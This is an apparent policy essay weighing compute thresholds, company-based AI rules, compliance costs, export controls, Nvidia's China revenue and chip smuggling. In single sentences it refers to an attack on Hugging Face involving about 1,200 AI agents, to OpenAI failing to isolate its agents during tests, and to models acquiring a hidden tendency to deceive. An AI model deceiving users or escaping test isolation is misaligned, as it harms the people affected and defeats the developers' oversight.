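In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. After the usual pre-training on text, OpenAI taught it to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in maths and coding, even though it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Heim and Koessler had expected such improvements to be too small to let a model skip several generations of scaling. The small models' results are evidence against that prediction, at least in maths and coding.

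They had also advised regulators to count only pre-training, because later training usually added about 1% to the total. By mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates of 10% to 20%, and many observers expected the share to rise. California's SB 53 avoids this mistake by counting later fine-tuning too, but that solves only part of the problem. An extra 20% barely changes where a model falls among thresholds that differ tenfold. If an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds more capability than one spent on pre-training, two models with the same total can differ greatly in what they can do.

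A complete count of training compute also requires many decisions about what to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether compute used in a failed run counts if the developer restarts it, whether a model trained on another model's text should be assigned some of that model's compute, and what would count as training if a model kept learning after its release. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

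A larger gap is that the threshold leaves out compute used for inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that a developer can improve a model's answers by spending more compute on each one. With enough inference compute, a model below the threshold might match one above it, although a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount might not make good use of most of it. But if the threshold included inference, whether a model crossed it would depend on how people used the model, which the developer cannot know when training ends.

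The number of copies matters as well. No one could have predicted from the training compute of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face that about 1,200 agents would be running. A register of large clusters would address this better than a training threshold, because running thousands of agents takes a lot of chips, whatever they were bought for. But it would also include many clusters that do nothing dangerous.

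Open-weight models are even harder to regulate through compute. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander (2026) expected in July that open-weight models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in 6 to 12 months if trends held. He also notes that most open-weight models are Chinese, so an American reporting law would not cover their developers. Once the weights are public, anyone can adapt them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so no workable threshold would detect it. Examining an American frontier model may therefore give a government several months to prepare defences before similar models are widely available, but it would not stop them from spreading.

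The European Commission can partly remedy this by classifying a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. But unless officials step in, the developer decides whether a small model is safe to release, as *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out.

### The knowledge problem

Free-market economists have a more general reason to distrust the number, known as the knowledge problem. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners cannot gather the knowledge they need, because it is scattered among many people and much of it concerns local, passing circumstances. Prices let people act on this knowledge without collecting it in one place. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

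To set a compute threshold well, a regulator would need to know:

- how much compute each dangerous capability requires
- how quickly that amount is falling
- how much capability developers can add after pre-training
- how well hospitals, banks and governments can defend themselves
- what the duties would cost the developers they cover.

The answers also go out of date. Heim and Koessler recommend reviewing a threshold at least every couple of months, which is too often for any legislature to manage.

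Some of this knowledge is scattered, as Hayek described. Developers know how much more efficient their own methods have become, and they keep that a trade secret. But nobody knows at what scale the next dangerous capability will appear, so on that question there is no scattered knowledge for a market to bring together.

Existing prices would not give a regulator the number either. The rent of an AI chip reflects what computing is worth to the people who pay for it, not the harm it could do to others. It would rise if AI became more profitable, even if AI became no more dangerous. Premiums for insurance against AI catastrophes would be a better signal, but insurers sell very little of it.

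Like Cochrane's point about foresight, Hayek's argument is much stronger against a cap on compute than against a reporting duty. Officials who set a cap too low would have little chance of noticing the mistake, because they would never see the useful models that developers had been unable to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that gathering the missing knowledge is arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now. Officials still should not expect too much from the reports, because a developer can fill in a FLOP total and test results but would find it hard to convey on a form an engineer's hunch that a new training method is about to work.

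### Would controls have to reach home computers?

Critics fear that chip controls will spread beyond data centres. If training needs less compute every year, or if people can train models by linking small machines over the internet, a government determined to control training may have to extend its controls to computers in people's homes.

Alexander answers this fear in his defence of Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI through its chips. One of the three estimates he relies on is that the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the same ratio and is probably his source. The largest decentralised runs it lists used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, against 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, so 0.1% is right for the top of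 that range, but the bottom is nearer 0.01%.

Slow connections are the main technical obstacle to training a model across many sites. At a typical home upload speed, the simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3. Developers get round this by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its results, and by compressing what it sends. These shortcuts waste compute, and Epoch AI calculates that a run spread over 10,000 sites might need six times as much as a centralised run of the same quality.

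The compute used in decentralised runs has been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough chips this decade. They could pass fixed thresholds much sooner. If they grew twentyfold a year from 6 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2025, they would pass the European threshold in about 11 months and 10²⁶ FLOP in under two years. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough power at its peak to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which would cross the European threshold but not the American ones.

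Such projects would weaken other controls too. Dean Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that lawmakers generally use a compute threshold to decide which cloud customers must identify themselves. If a project rents a little computing time from each of many providers, its use of each one may fall below that threshold.

Large companies also split training runs between their own data centres, but this is much less of a problem for regulators because each site is still very large and has a known owner. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this practice from community training over the internet.

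The second estimate, which Alexander attributes to Plan A, is that training one frontier model would take about 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A rough calculation suggests this is plausible. Epoch AI puts the effective training speed of one of the largest data centres at 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Assuming the world has 5 billion phones and computers, 5% to 10% of them would each have to average 0.6 to 1.2 trillion useful operations a second, day and night, to match that speed. A good laptop might manage this, but many phones would not. Alexander can barely imagine even the Chinese government enlisting so many devices, and it could not do so secretly.

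That addresses the fear for today's frontier models, but the share of devices needed would shrink as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a group reproducing the same capability three years later would need only about 0.2% to 0.4% of today's devices.

The third estimate concerns growth in consumer hardware. According to Alexander, Plan A would consider limits if production were heading for about twice its current level. It might introduce tradable permits or have chipmakers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects consumer computing power to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, but gives no calculation. Doubling in nine years would require growth of only 8% a year. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that ordinary graphics chips double their performance per dollar every 2.5 years, so even constant spending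 on them would buy twice as much computing power by early 2029. Alexander's date therefore looks too late for computing power, though it may be right for the number of devices.

The critics have a point, since supporters of a very strict plan do foresee limits on consumer hardware in some circumstances. The risk depends on what the controls are for. A government that only wants to monitor the largest training runs can limit its controls to data centres, because those runs will still need AI chips. To permanently prevent anyone from having a particular capability, however, it would have to control smaller and smaller machines. Sastry and colleagues accept that many ways of governing compute will become less effective over time.

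A domestic control should state whether gaming cards count as AI chips. Alexander reassures readers that an H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper device can't contain one. That is true of laptops and phones, but the best gaming cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100's speed. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* advises BIS to keep treating data-centre and consumer chips differently for now, because chip designers could find ways around a purely technical definition.

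### Uses, models or companies

A government can instead regulate what people do with AI, as Thierer recommends, or regulate the companies that develop the most advanced models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. In their example, the rules would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI.

OpenAI makes a useful test case because it trains large and small models, sells them to other businesses and rents most of its chips.

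| What the rule targets | Example of a trigger | Who has duties because of OpenAI's models | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans or health care | OpenAI and the larger businesses that use its models for such decisions | Dangers during training or inside OpenAI |
| Models | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | OpenAI, almost certainly for GPT-6 Astra but not for o1-mini | Small models that reason well or work in large groups |
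| Companies | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | OpenAI, for all its work, including unreleased models | Dangerous models from smaller developers |
| Hardware | A cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second | Whoever holds the cluster, often Microsoft or Oracle | What the chips are computing |

Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, illustrates Hammond's point that rules on how AI is used can affect far more people than rules on the technology itself. It would have required impact assessments for AI systems that influenced access to jobs, credit and other important services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also point out that users cannot detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired during training.

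A company-based rule can cover risks that are not properties of any one model, such as a spy stealing a developer's training methods or an employee sabotaging its safety systems unnoticed. It could also cover how a developer isolates its agents during tests, which is where OpenAI failed in July. The government would not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company could report on all its models at regular intervals.

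The $1 billion figure is as arbitrary as 10²⁶ FLOP, but it should need revising less often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their methods, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its algorithms. A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected companies as one.

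Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider mixed rules. For example, a company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP could have duties covering all its risky activities. The revenue tests in the California and New York laws similarly protect small developers from the heaviest duties as computing becomes cheaper.

The greatest weakness of a company-based rule is that it would exempt a developer that trained as cheaply as DeepSeek and had a total research budget below $1 billion, even if its model were dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread far behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing and using powerful models might then be conceivable, but they warn that such limits would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident that society should invest heavily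 in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

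## Estimate what the control would cost

A chip control can cost money in four ways: companies spend staff time complying with it, AI chips become more expensive, chipmakers lose foreign customers, and useful products arrive late or never. People who argue about the cost of regulation often take an estimate of one of these costs and apply it to a control that mainly causes another. Anyone judging a proposal should therefore work out which costs it would cause before looking at any estimate.

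| Cost | Controls that cause most of it | How researchers measure it | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Reports, customer checks, licences | Hours of staff time multiplied by pay | One official estimate, which industry disputes |
| Dearer chips | Inspections, security standards, built-in hardware features | Price with the control against price without it | Guesses |
| Lost foreign sales | Export licences and bans | Affected suppliers against similar unaffected ones | Fairly good up to 2022, weaker for today's AI chips |
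| Late or missing products | Caps, approval before training or release | New products before and after a law, or economic models | Good for one European privacy law, poor for AI |

### Paperwork

The most useful official figure is BIS's estimate that the survey in its proposed reporting rule would take the affected companies a combined 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

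The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours among 15 companies and got 333 hours each. It told BIS that this "vastly underestimates" the work but gave no alternative figure (CCIA 2024). BIS did not show how it had reached 5,000 hours. If only about five companies had to report, as Winter and Bullock assume, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

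The dispute matters less than it seems, because any run large enough to trigger the duty is very expensive. The next table assumes that lawyers and engineers cost $200 an hour and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $520 million, as before.

| BIS's error | Hours per company each year | Cost | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | $67,000 | 0.01% |
| Ten times too low | 3,330 | $670,000 | 0.13% |
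| A hundred times too low | 33,300 | $6.7 million | 1.3% |

In the last row, the company would need about 17 full-time employees to answer BIS's questions. That number is implausibly high for a quarterly survey, but even that many employees would add little to the cost of training.

The deadlines could be a bigger nuisance than the hours of work. A company would have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. The people who know the answers are often the engineers in charge of the training run. CCIA asked for 60 days to answer and for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter.

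Two reports a year would be a reasonable concession. Each report has to cover the company's plans for the following six months, so BIS would still learn about planned runs in advance. One report a year would leave a gap, because a company could plan and finish a 39-day run between reports.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of a leak. Suppose a developer's training methods and security plans are worth $1 billion to it, and that giving them to the government adds a 0.1% chance each year that a rival gets them. The expected loss is $1 million a year, 15 times the cost of the hours in BIS's estimate. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a developer should worry more about how BIS stores its answers than about how long they take to write. CCIA asked for a more secure way to submit answers than email and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests, both of which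 would cost little to grant.

BIS's figure is too low for measures that require more than a report, such as the EU AI Act, which requires testing, or the FRONTIER Act, which requires yearly audits. A legislator who wants to copy those requirements should ask for a separate estimate, since expert testers and auditors could easily cost more than the paperwork.

### Why small firms pay more, and whether thresholds protect them

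Some compliance costs are fixed, meaning they are nearly the same for companies of any size. A company with ten reportable models needs much the same things as a company with one: a lawyer who understands the rule, a secure way to send information and somebody to answer officials.

Suppose complying with a rule costs $5 million a year. A developer with a $1 billion budget would spend 0.5% of it on compliance and might not notice. A developer with a $20 million budget would spend 25%, giving up a quarter of the engineers and computing time it could otherwise pay for. A rule that is a minor expense for one company can therefore put its competitor out of business, which is one reason large firms sometimes lobby for rules that small ones oppose. The $5 million figure is deliberately high. At $200 an hour, it would pay for 25,000 hours of work, 75 times BIS's average.

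A compute threshold protects small developers if it is high enough. At the rental price used throughout, a company that spent its whole $20 million budget on one training run would get about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. It could not afford a reportable cluster either, since 100,000 H100s would cost $4 billion at $40,000 a chip.

This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a FLOP fell by 30% a year, $20 million would buy a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three years and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine. A small company could therefore cross the European threshold before the end of the decade without growing. Either a revenue test like those in California and New York or a threshold that rose over time would solve this problem. BIS said it would update its thresholds, but a small company can't plan around a promise that officials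 may not keep.

A low threshold would offer no protection from compliance costs. If a domestic reporting rule used the same threshold as BIS's November rule on remote access, about 750 H100s, it would apply to a business spending roughly $37 million a year to rent chips. A $5 million compliance bill would equal about 14% of that business's spending on chips.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) warned on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the rule's thresholds could burden open-source projects. Most such projects are too small to be affected. But BIS's definition of a company included universities and research centres, so a group of them that trained a very large public model would have had the same duties as OpenAI without OpenAI's income. Exempting non-profit projects would be risky, because a public model can be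 as dangerous as a commercial one. The government could instead pay their compliance costs, which would be small if BIS's estimate is even roughly right.

### Dearer chips

The strictest proposals would cost far more than a survey. Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and submit to inspections. Data centres would need strong protection against cyberattacks, and either government would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander guesses that all this would raise the price of AI chips by "a few percent", though he admits he doesn't know. He expects nobody to notice the increase for long, because the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year.

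His figure for the trend looks about right. The doubling time of 2.1 years that Heim and Koessler cite works out at a fall of about 28% a year in the price of a FLOP. If the trend continues at 30%, a one-off price rise delays buyers by the following amounts:

| Price rise caused by the control | Time until prices are back where they were |
|---|---|
| 3% | 30 days |
| 5% | 50 days |
| 10% | 3 months |
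| 25% | 7½ months |

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* is therefore correct that a few percent would be a short setback for the progress of AI. But the control would still cost money while prices fell, because they would have fallen further without it. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, or about $430 billion a year at that rate. Paying 3% more for the same equipment would cost buyers an extra $13 billion a year. In the starting case of the break-even calculation, acting a year earlier was worth only $10 billion. A few percent may therefore be too much to pay unless the control is more effective, or the danger greater, than that case assumed.

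Buyers might not pay the whole amount. While chips are scarce, their price depends mainly on what customers will pay, not on what they cost to make. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% in the quarter to July 2026, so making its products took only a quarter of its revenue. A new requirement on Nvidia, such as registering its sales, would probably reduce its profits before it raised prices. By contrast, if data centres had to add guards, inspections and better cybersecurity, their owners would pay for these and try to recover the money from the people who rent their chips.

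Alexander supports his guess by comparing chips with addictive medicines. American factories and pharmacies that handle drugs such as Xanax must also register and admit inspectors, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. This is good evidence that a heavily regulated product can be cheap. It doesn't show how much regulation adds to the price, because nobody knows what Xanax would cost without it. A data centre is also much harder to secure than a pharmacy cupboard.

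Delay is another cost to estimate. Alexander concedes that the drug rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. A 30-day delay in opening a data centre with 100,000 H100s would waste about $400 million of computing time at $5.60 per chip-hour, about 6,000 times BIS's estimate of a company's yearly reporting cost. A rule that makes the owner wait for an inspector could therefore cost far more than one that lets the owner switch on the chips and report them afterwards. If inspections are necessary, a deadline after which the owner may start anyway would limit the loss.

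Alexander's guess covers a whole package, and he doesn't break it down by part. Most of the expense probably comes from security and hardware changes. A quarterly report from a few developers should not visibly affect chip prices. Export controls could lower prices for American buyers for a while, since chips that can't be sold abroad would be left for the home market.

### What export controls cost American suppliers

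The evidence on lost sales is much better. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined what happened to American companies when BIS put their Chinese customers on its restricted lists. American companies generally need a licence to sell controlled goods to customers on the strictest lists, and BIS usually refuses it.

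The economists collected the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes from the lists and matched them with a commercial database of who supplies whom. They found 156 affected American suppliers whose share prices they could follow, and 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which BIS listed a supplier's customer. They compared each supplier's revenue, profits and jobs with those of other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

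In the 20 days after an announcement, an affected supplier's shares fell by 2.5% on average, after adjusting for the wider market. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the economists put the total loss at $130 billion. Revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6% relative to similar companies. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks also charged the suppliers more and lent to them for shorter periods. Investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

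Over the next three years, suppliers gained no significant number of new customers in the United States or in friendly countries to replace the lost business. They also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, ending 50% to 75% more of these relationships than they otherwise would have. The economists think suppliers feared future controls, or worried that an unlisted customer would resell the goods to a listed one.

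The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They found new Chinese suppliers and kept roughly the same number of suppliers, while foreign companies that already sold to them gained revenue. The economists' main example is ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese firms for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales. American suppliers lost the business, and for a time China still got much of the technology.

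This is a careful study, and its comparison with similar exporters makes it unlikely that the results merely reflect the trade war or a bad year for electronics. But the $130 billion is a one-off loss of market value, added up over events across 12 years, so critics of export controls should not treat it as a yearly cost. The total could also be much smaller or larger, because the likely range for the fall in share prices in the days around the announcement was 1.5% to 3.8%. Nvidia alone made about $130 billion in profit in two quarters at its autumn 2026 rate.

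The way Crosignani and colleagues selected suppliers could also inflate their estimates of the average harm to revenue and jobs. When BIS had listed a Chinese parent company several times, they kept the supplier only if its shares reacted worst to the first listing. This excluded 17 of the 156 cases, mostly ones in which the first listing hardly affected the supplier. They report that including those cases gives similar but noisier results.

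*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a companion study by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found lower returns and higher volatility at mutual funds that held the suppliers' shares. Adding the funds' losses to the $130 billion would count the same fall in share prices twice.

Neither study measures the military benefit of keeping technology from China, so their results would be the same whether an export control was worth $130 billion or nothing.

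### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia has more at stake in export controls on AI chips than any other company. The following figures come from the *Segment Information* in its annual accounts.

| Fiscal year ending | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
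| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

All three years in the table came after the first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, and the controls grew tighter over that period. Sales to China doubled in the second year because demand for AI chips was rising fast everywhere and Nvidia could still sell weaker models there. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China one of those models, the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result.

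Comparisons with Nvidia's older reports can mislead. During the last of these years, Nvidia began sorting sales by where the direct customer has its headquarters instead of where the chips go, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). A chip that a Beijing company buys for its data centre in Malaysia therefore counts as a Chinese sale, but one that it rents from a Malaysian owner does not.

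If Chinese customers had kept their 19% share, they would have spent about $47 billion in the year to January 2026, $27 billion more than they did. That is a simple estimate of the loss, but it assumes that Nvidia could have made the extra chips. If Nvidia was already selling everything it could produce, more chips for China would have meant fewer for other customers, and the controls changed who bought the chips without reducing Nvidia's revenue by nearly that much.

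The events of autumn 2026 support this second view. CBS News reported in *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* that licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, about 2% of revenue, and that Nvidia had stopped those sales. Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia still expected its revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the next quarter, with no data-centre computing sales to China.

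Nvidia gave no reason for stopping H200 shipments to China, which Washington had permitted. Beijing was also limiting imports to encourage Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Chinese policy therefore caused some of Nvidia's lost sales, and relaxing American rules would not bring them back.

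Forecasts of what the November rule would cost differ widely. The investment bank Jefferies thought it might take $44 billion to $62 billion off Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the next year, or 10% to 14% of the current yearly rate, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the company had so many unfilled orders that the rule would not affect its total revenue.

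Kress had an obvious interest in calming investors, but her argument fits a market in which memory chips are scarce. It also explains why Nvidia's experience differs from that of the suppliers in the New York study, who could not find new customers. A company with a waiting list can replace a lost buyer at once. Export controls should therefore cost chipmakers more once the shortage ends, which Epoch AI does not expect before 2028. Estimates that rely on Kress's argument may need to be revised then.

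### Why these losses tell us little about domestic reporting

A domestic reporting rule would not cause the lost sales that export controls do. Opponents sometimes cite those losses as evidence that chip rules are expensive, but revenue at the suppliers in the New York study fell 8.6% because the government stopped them from selling to certain customers. A developer that reports a training run can still buy every chip it wants, train the model and sell it to anyone.

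One finding of the New York study does carry over to domestic rules. Suppliers cut off many Chinese customers whom the law still allowed them to serve, apparently for fear of breaking it by accident. Developers could react similarly to a vague domestic rule, for example by keeping a model just below a threshold or refusing to share computing time with a university. CCIA complained that BIS's proposal did not define "training" clearly and asked for a list of activities that companies need not report. Such a list would cost the government almost nothing, and the suppliers' excessive caution is a good reason to include one.

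### Products that arrive late or never

The largest possible cost is also the hardest to measure. When a rule prevents a company from developing a product, the public loses whatever the product would have been worth. This loss is an opportunity cost, the value of the best forgone alternative, and it does not appear in any company's accounts.

Free-market critics of state AI laws mainly argue that a rule that slows AI developers also slows the factories and drug researchers who would use their models. They compare AI with electricity and the steam engine, which improved almost every other industry. They especially worry about rules that require a new approval whenever a company alters a model or gives it a new task. They would prefer states to study their existing laws first and to relax some of them for companies willing to run supervised trials, as Utah has done.

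An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The high price of regulating AI*, calls fragmented regulation "a tax on experimentation" and argues that the light rules of the early internet made it cheaper for new firms to start. Each form adds a fixed cost, so three different state forms cost a small developer more than one federal form, even if each is easy.

The gap in value between American and European technology companies is poor evidence about the effects of regulation. Critics often point out that the European Union's seven largest technology companies are together worth about a twentieth as much as the seven largest American ones. But Europe also has less venture capital, many languages and separate national markets, and much of the gap opened before the EU passed its strictest technology laws.

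Stronger evidence comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. The economists Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Free-market writers can fairly cite the law as a well-meant rule that removed many products, including some that people would have found useful.

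The privacy law is a weak analogy for a required report on large training runs, though, because it applied to practically anyone who handled Europeans' personal data. That included a student with a free app and no income, who may give up rather than read the law. A company that can spend $520 million on a training run will hire a lawyer. Few companies work at the frontier, mainly because chips are expensive, and a report that adds 0.01% or even 1% to the cost should put off very few of them.

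The analogy fits broad controls much better. A register of everyone who owns an AI chip, or identity checks on every cloud customer, would affect many small businesses as the privacy law did. A cap on compute would go further and forbid some products.

Business groups have tried to estimate the harm from state AI laws. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's 2024 AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. The Chamber extended the method to the whole country and estimated a loss of 92,000 jobs if such a law slowed small businesses' investment in AI, or up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of output if it lowered productivity by 1%.

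These figures come from economic models and depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions. The Chamber's higher estimate of job losses is almost eight times its lower one. The totals are also hard to reconcile, since Colorado has only about a fiftieth of the American economy but its projected loss of output is more than an eighth of the projected national loss. Colorado has since replaced the law, so nobody will be able to check the projections against events. The law also regulated the use of AI in decisions about people, so it affected ordinary employers and lenders. A judge should give the projections little weight when estimating the cost of a chip control.

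A rough calculation is more useful for controls that cause delay. If a new model would be worth *V* dollars a year to its users and a control delays it by *d* days, the loss is about *V* × *d* ÷ 365. A 30-day delay would cost about $4.1 billion for a model worth $50 billion a year, and about $410 million for one worth $5 billion. The larger loss is about two-fifths of the $10 billion benefit in the break-even calculation's starting case.

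Governments have already imposed delays of this length. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, its customers lost access to models they were already using. Nobody has published a good estimate of what that cost them. The reports BIS proposed required no approval, so they would not have caused such a delay.

### The AI Diffusion Rule as an example

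The AI Diffusion Rule is a good test of the free-market case because it would have imposed all four costs. It set licence requirements, conditions for cloud companies, and a default allowance of about 50,000 high-end chips per country. At $40,000 a chip, each allowance was worth $2 billion, less than the cost of one very large data centre.

Critics could make a strong argument from these limits. A hospital group or telephone company in a friendly country such as India or Brazil might have waited months for chips, paid an American cloud company instead, or gone to a Chinese supplier. A customer that builds its software around Huawei's chips may not return to American suppliers when the rule changes. The New York study suggests that American suppliers would also have refused some sales that the rule allowed.

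Defenders of the rule have a good short-term answer. Nvidia could not meet demand, so a chip that BIS kept out of one country would have gone to a buyer in another. The rule also let a customer order about 1,700 H100s a year (roughly $68 million of hardware) without a licence, enough for most hospitals and universities. Huawei, which is far behind Nvidia in high-speed memory, could not have supplied much.

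Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of how much revenue was at risk. Direct customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China paid it $4.3 billion in the year to January 2026, or 2% of its revenue. Taiwanese customers paid $42.3 billion, but many of them build servers for other companies, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre sales to them were for end customers in the United States and Europe. That leaves at most about $10 billion of the Taiwanese sales for the rest of the world, including allies such as Japan that had no limit under the rule.

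On these figures, the rule would have put at most about 7% of Nvidia's revenue at risk through those two groups of customers, and Nvidia could have resold most of the chips while the shortage lasted. The true share was probably higher, because American server makers and cloud companies also send chips abroad, and their purchases count as American. The rule would have cost foreign buyers more relative to their size, and an American estimate based only on Nvidia's sales would leave out that cost.

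## Check whether the control can be enforced

A control that only honest companies obey imposes its full cost but provides little of its benefit. Suppose a rule would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year if everyone complied, and costs the companies that obey it $3 billion. If the people responsible for half the danger ignore it, the benefit falls to $5 billion but the cost stays the same. If they are responsible for more than 70% of the danger, the rule costs more than the harm it prevents. Both sides should care about enforcement, because critics don't want law-abiding companies to lose business to cheats, and supporters have most reason to fear people who would hide what they are doing.

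Domestic reporting duties are easier to enforce than export controls, because they bind a few well-known companies with American offices and bank accounts. BIS can't easily see what happens to a chip after it leaves the country, and the buyer may own nothing that an American court can seize.

### The scale of chip smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute but only 3% of the world's, and less than half of what Colossus 2 now holds.

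The evidence comes from prosecutors and journalists, whose allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, the Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, though in the indictment it explicitly claims only that $510 million of servers reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. It is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for this. Infobae reported that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and maintains that it obeys export law.

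Epoch AI had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected to estimate the total from alleged cases. If 150,000 of the alleged chips really arrived and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. If they detect 80%, it is under 190,000, and if they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, based partly on research into tax evasion. It estimated 530,000 chips from the diversion cases and, separately, 700,000 from the resale market inside China. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but both estimates rely on press reports and guesswork. Smuggling on the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips is likely, but the 660,000 figure is only a rough estimate.

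Nvidia played down chip diversion for a long time. Jensen Huang claimed in 2025 that there was no evidence of any, and in October 2026 the company still called the known amount insignificant. In December, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang acknowledged under oath that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). The research group C4ADS (2026) had concluded in September, using trade and corporate records, that restricted Nvidia chips were likely still reaching Chinese users.

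Smuggling continues because it is profitable. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys $100 million of chips and resells them for $150 million would make $12.5 million on average even if officials seized one shipment in four. He would break even if they seized one in three, or one in two if he resold the chips for double what he paid. Fines and prison also deter smugglers. But officials can trace a past shipment more easily than they can stop one, so the share they seize is probably well below the share they eventually detect.

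Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. If, for example, 2,000 foreign sites held controlled chips and two officers spent a week at each site twice a year, BIS would need about 170 full-time inspectors for inspections alone. A bill that relies on inspections should therefore fund a specific number of inspectors.

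### What the Chip Security Act would require

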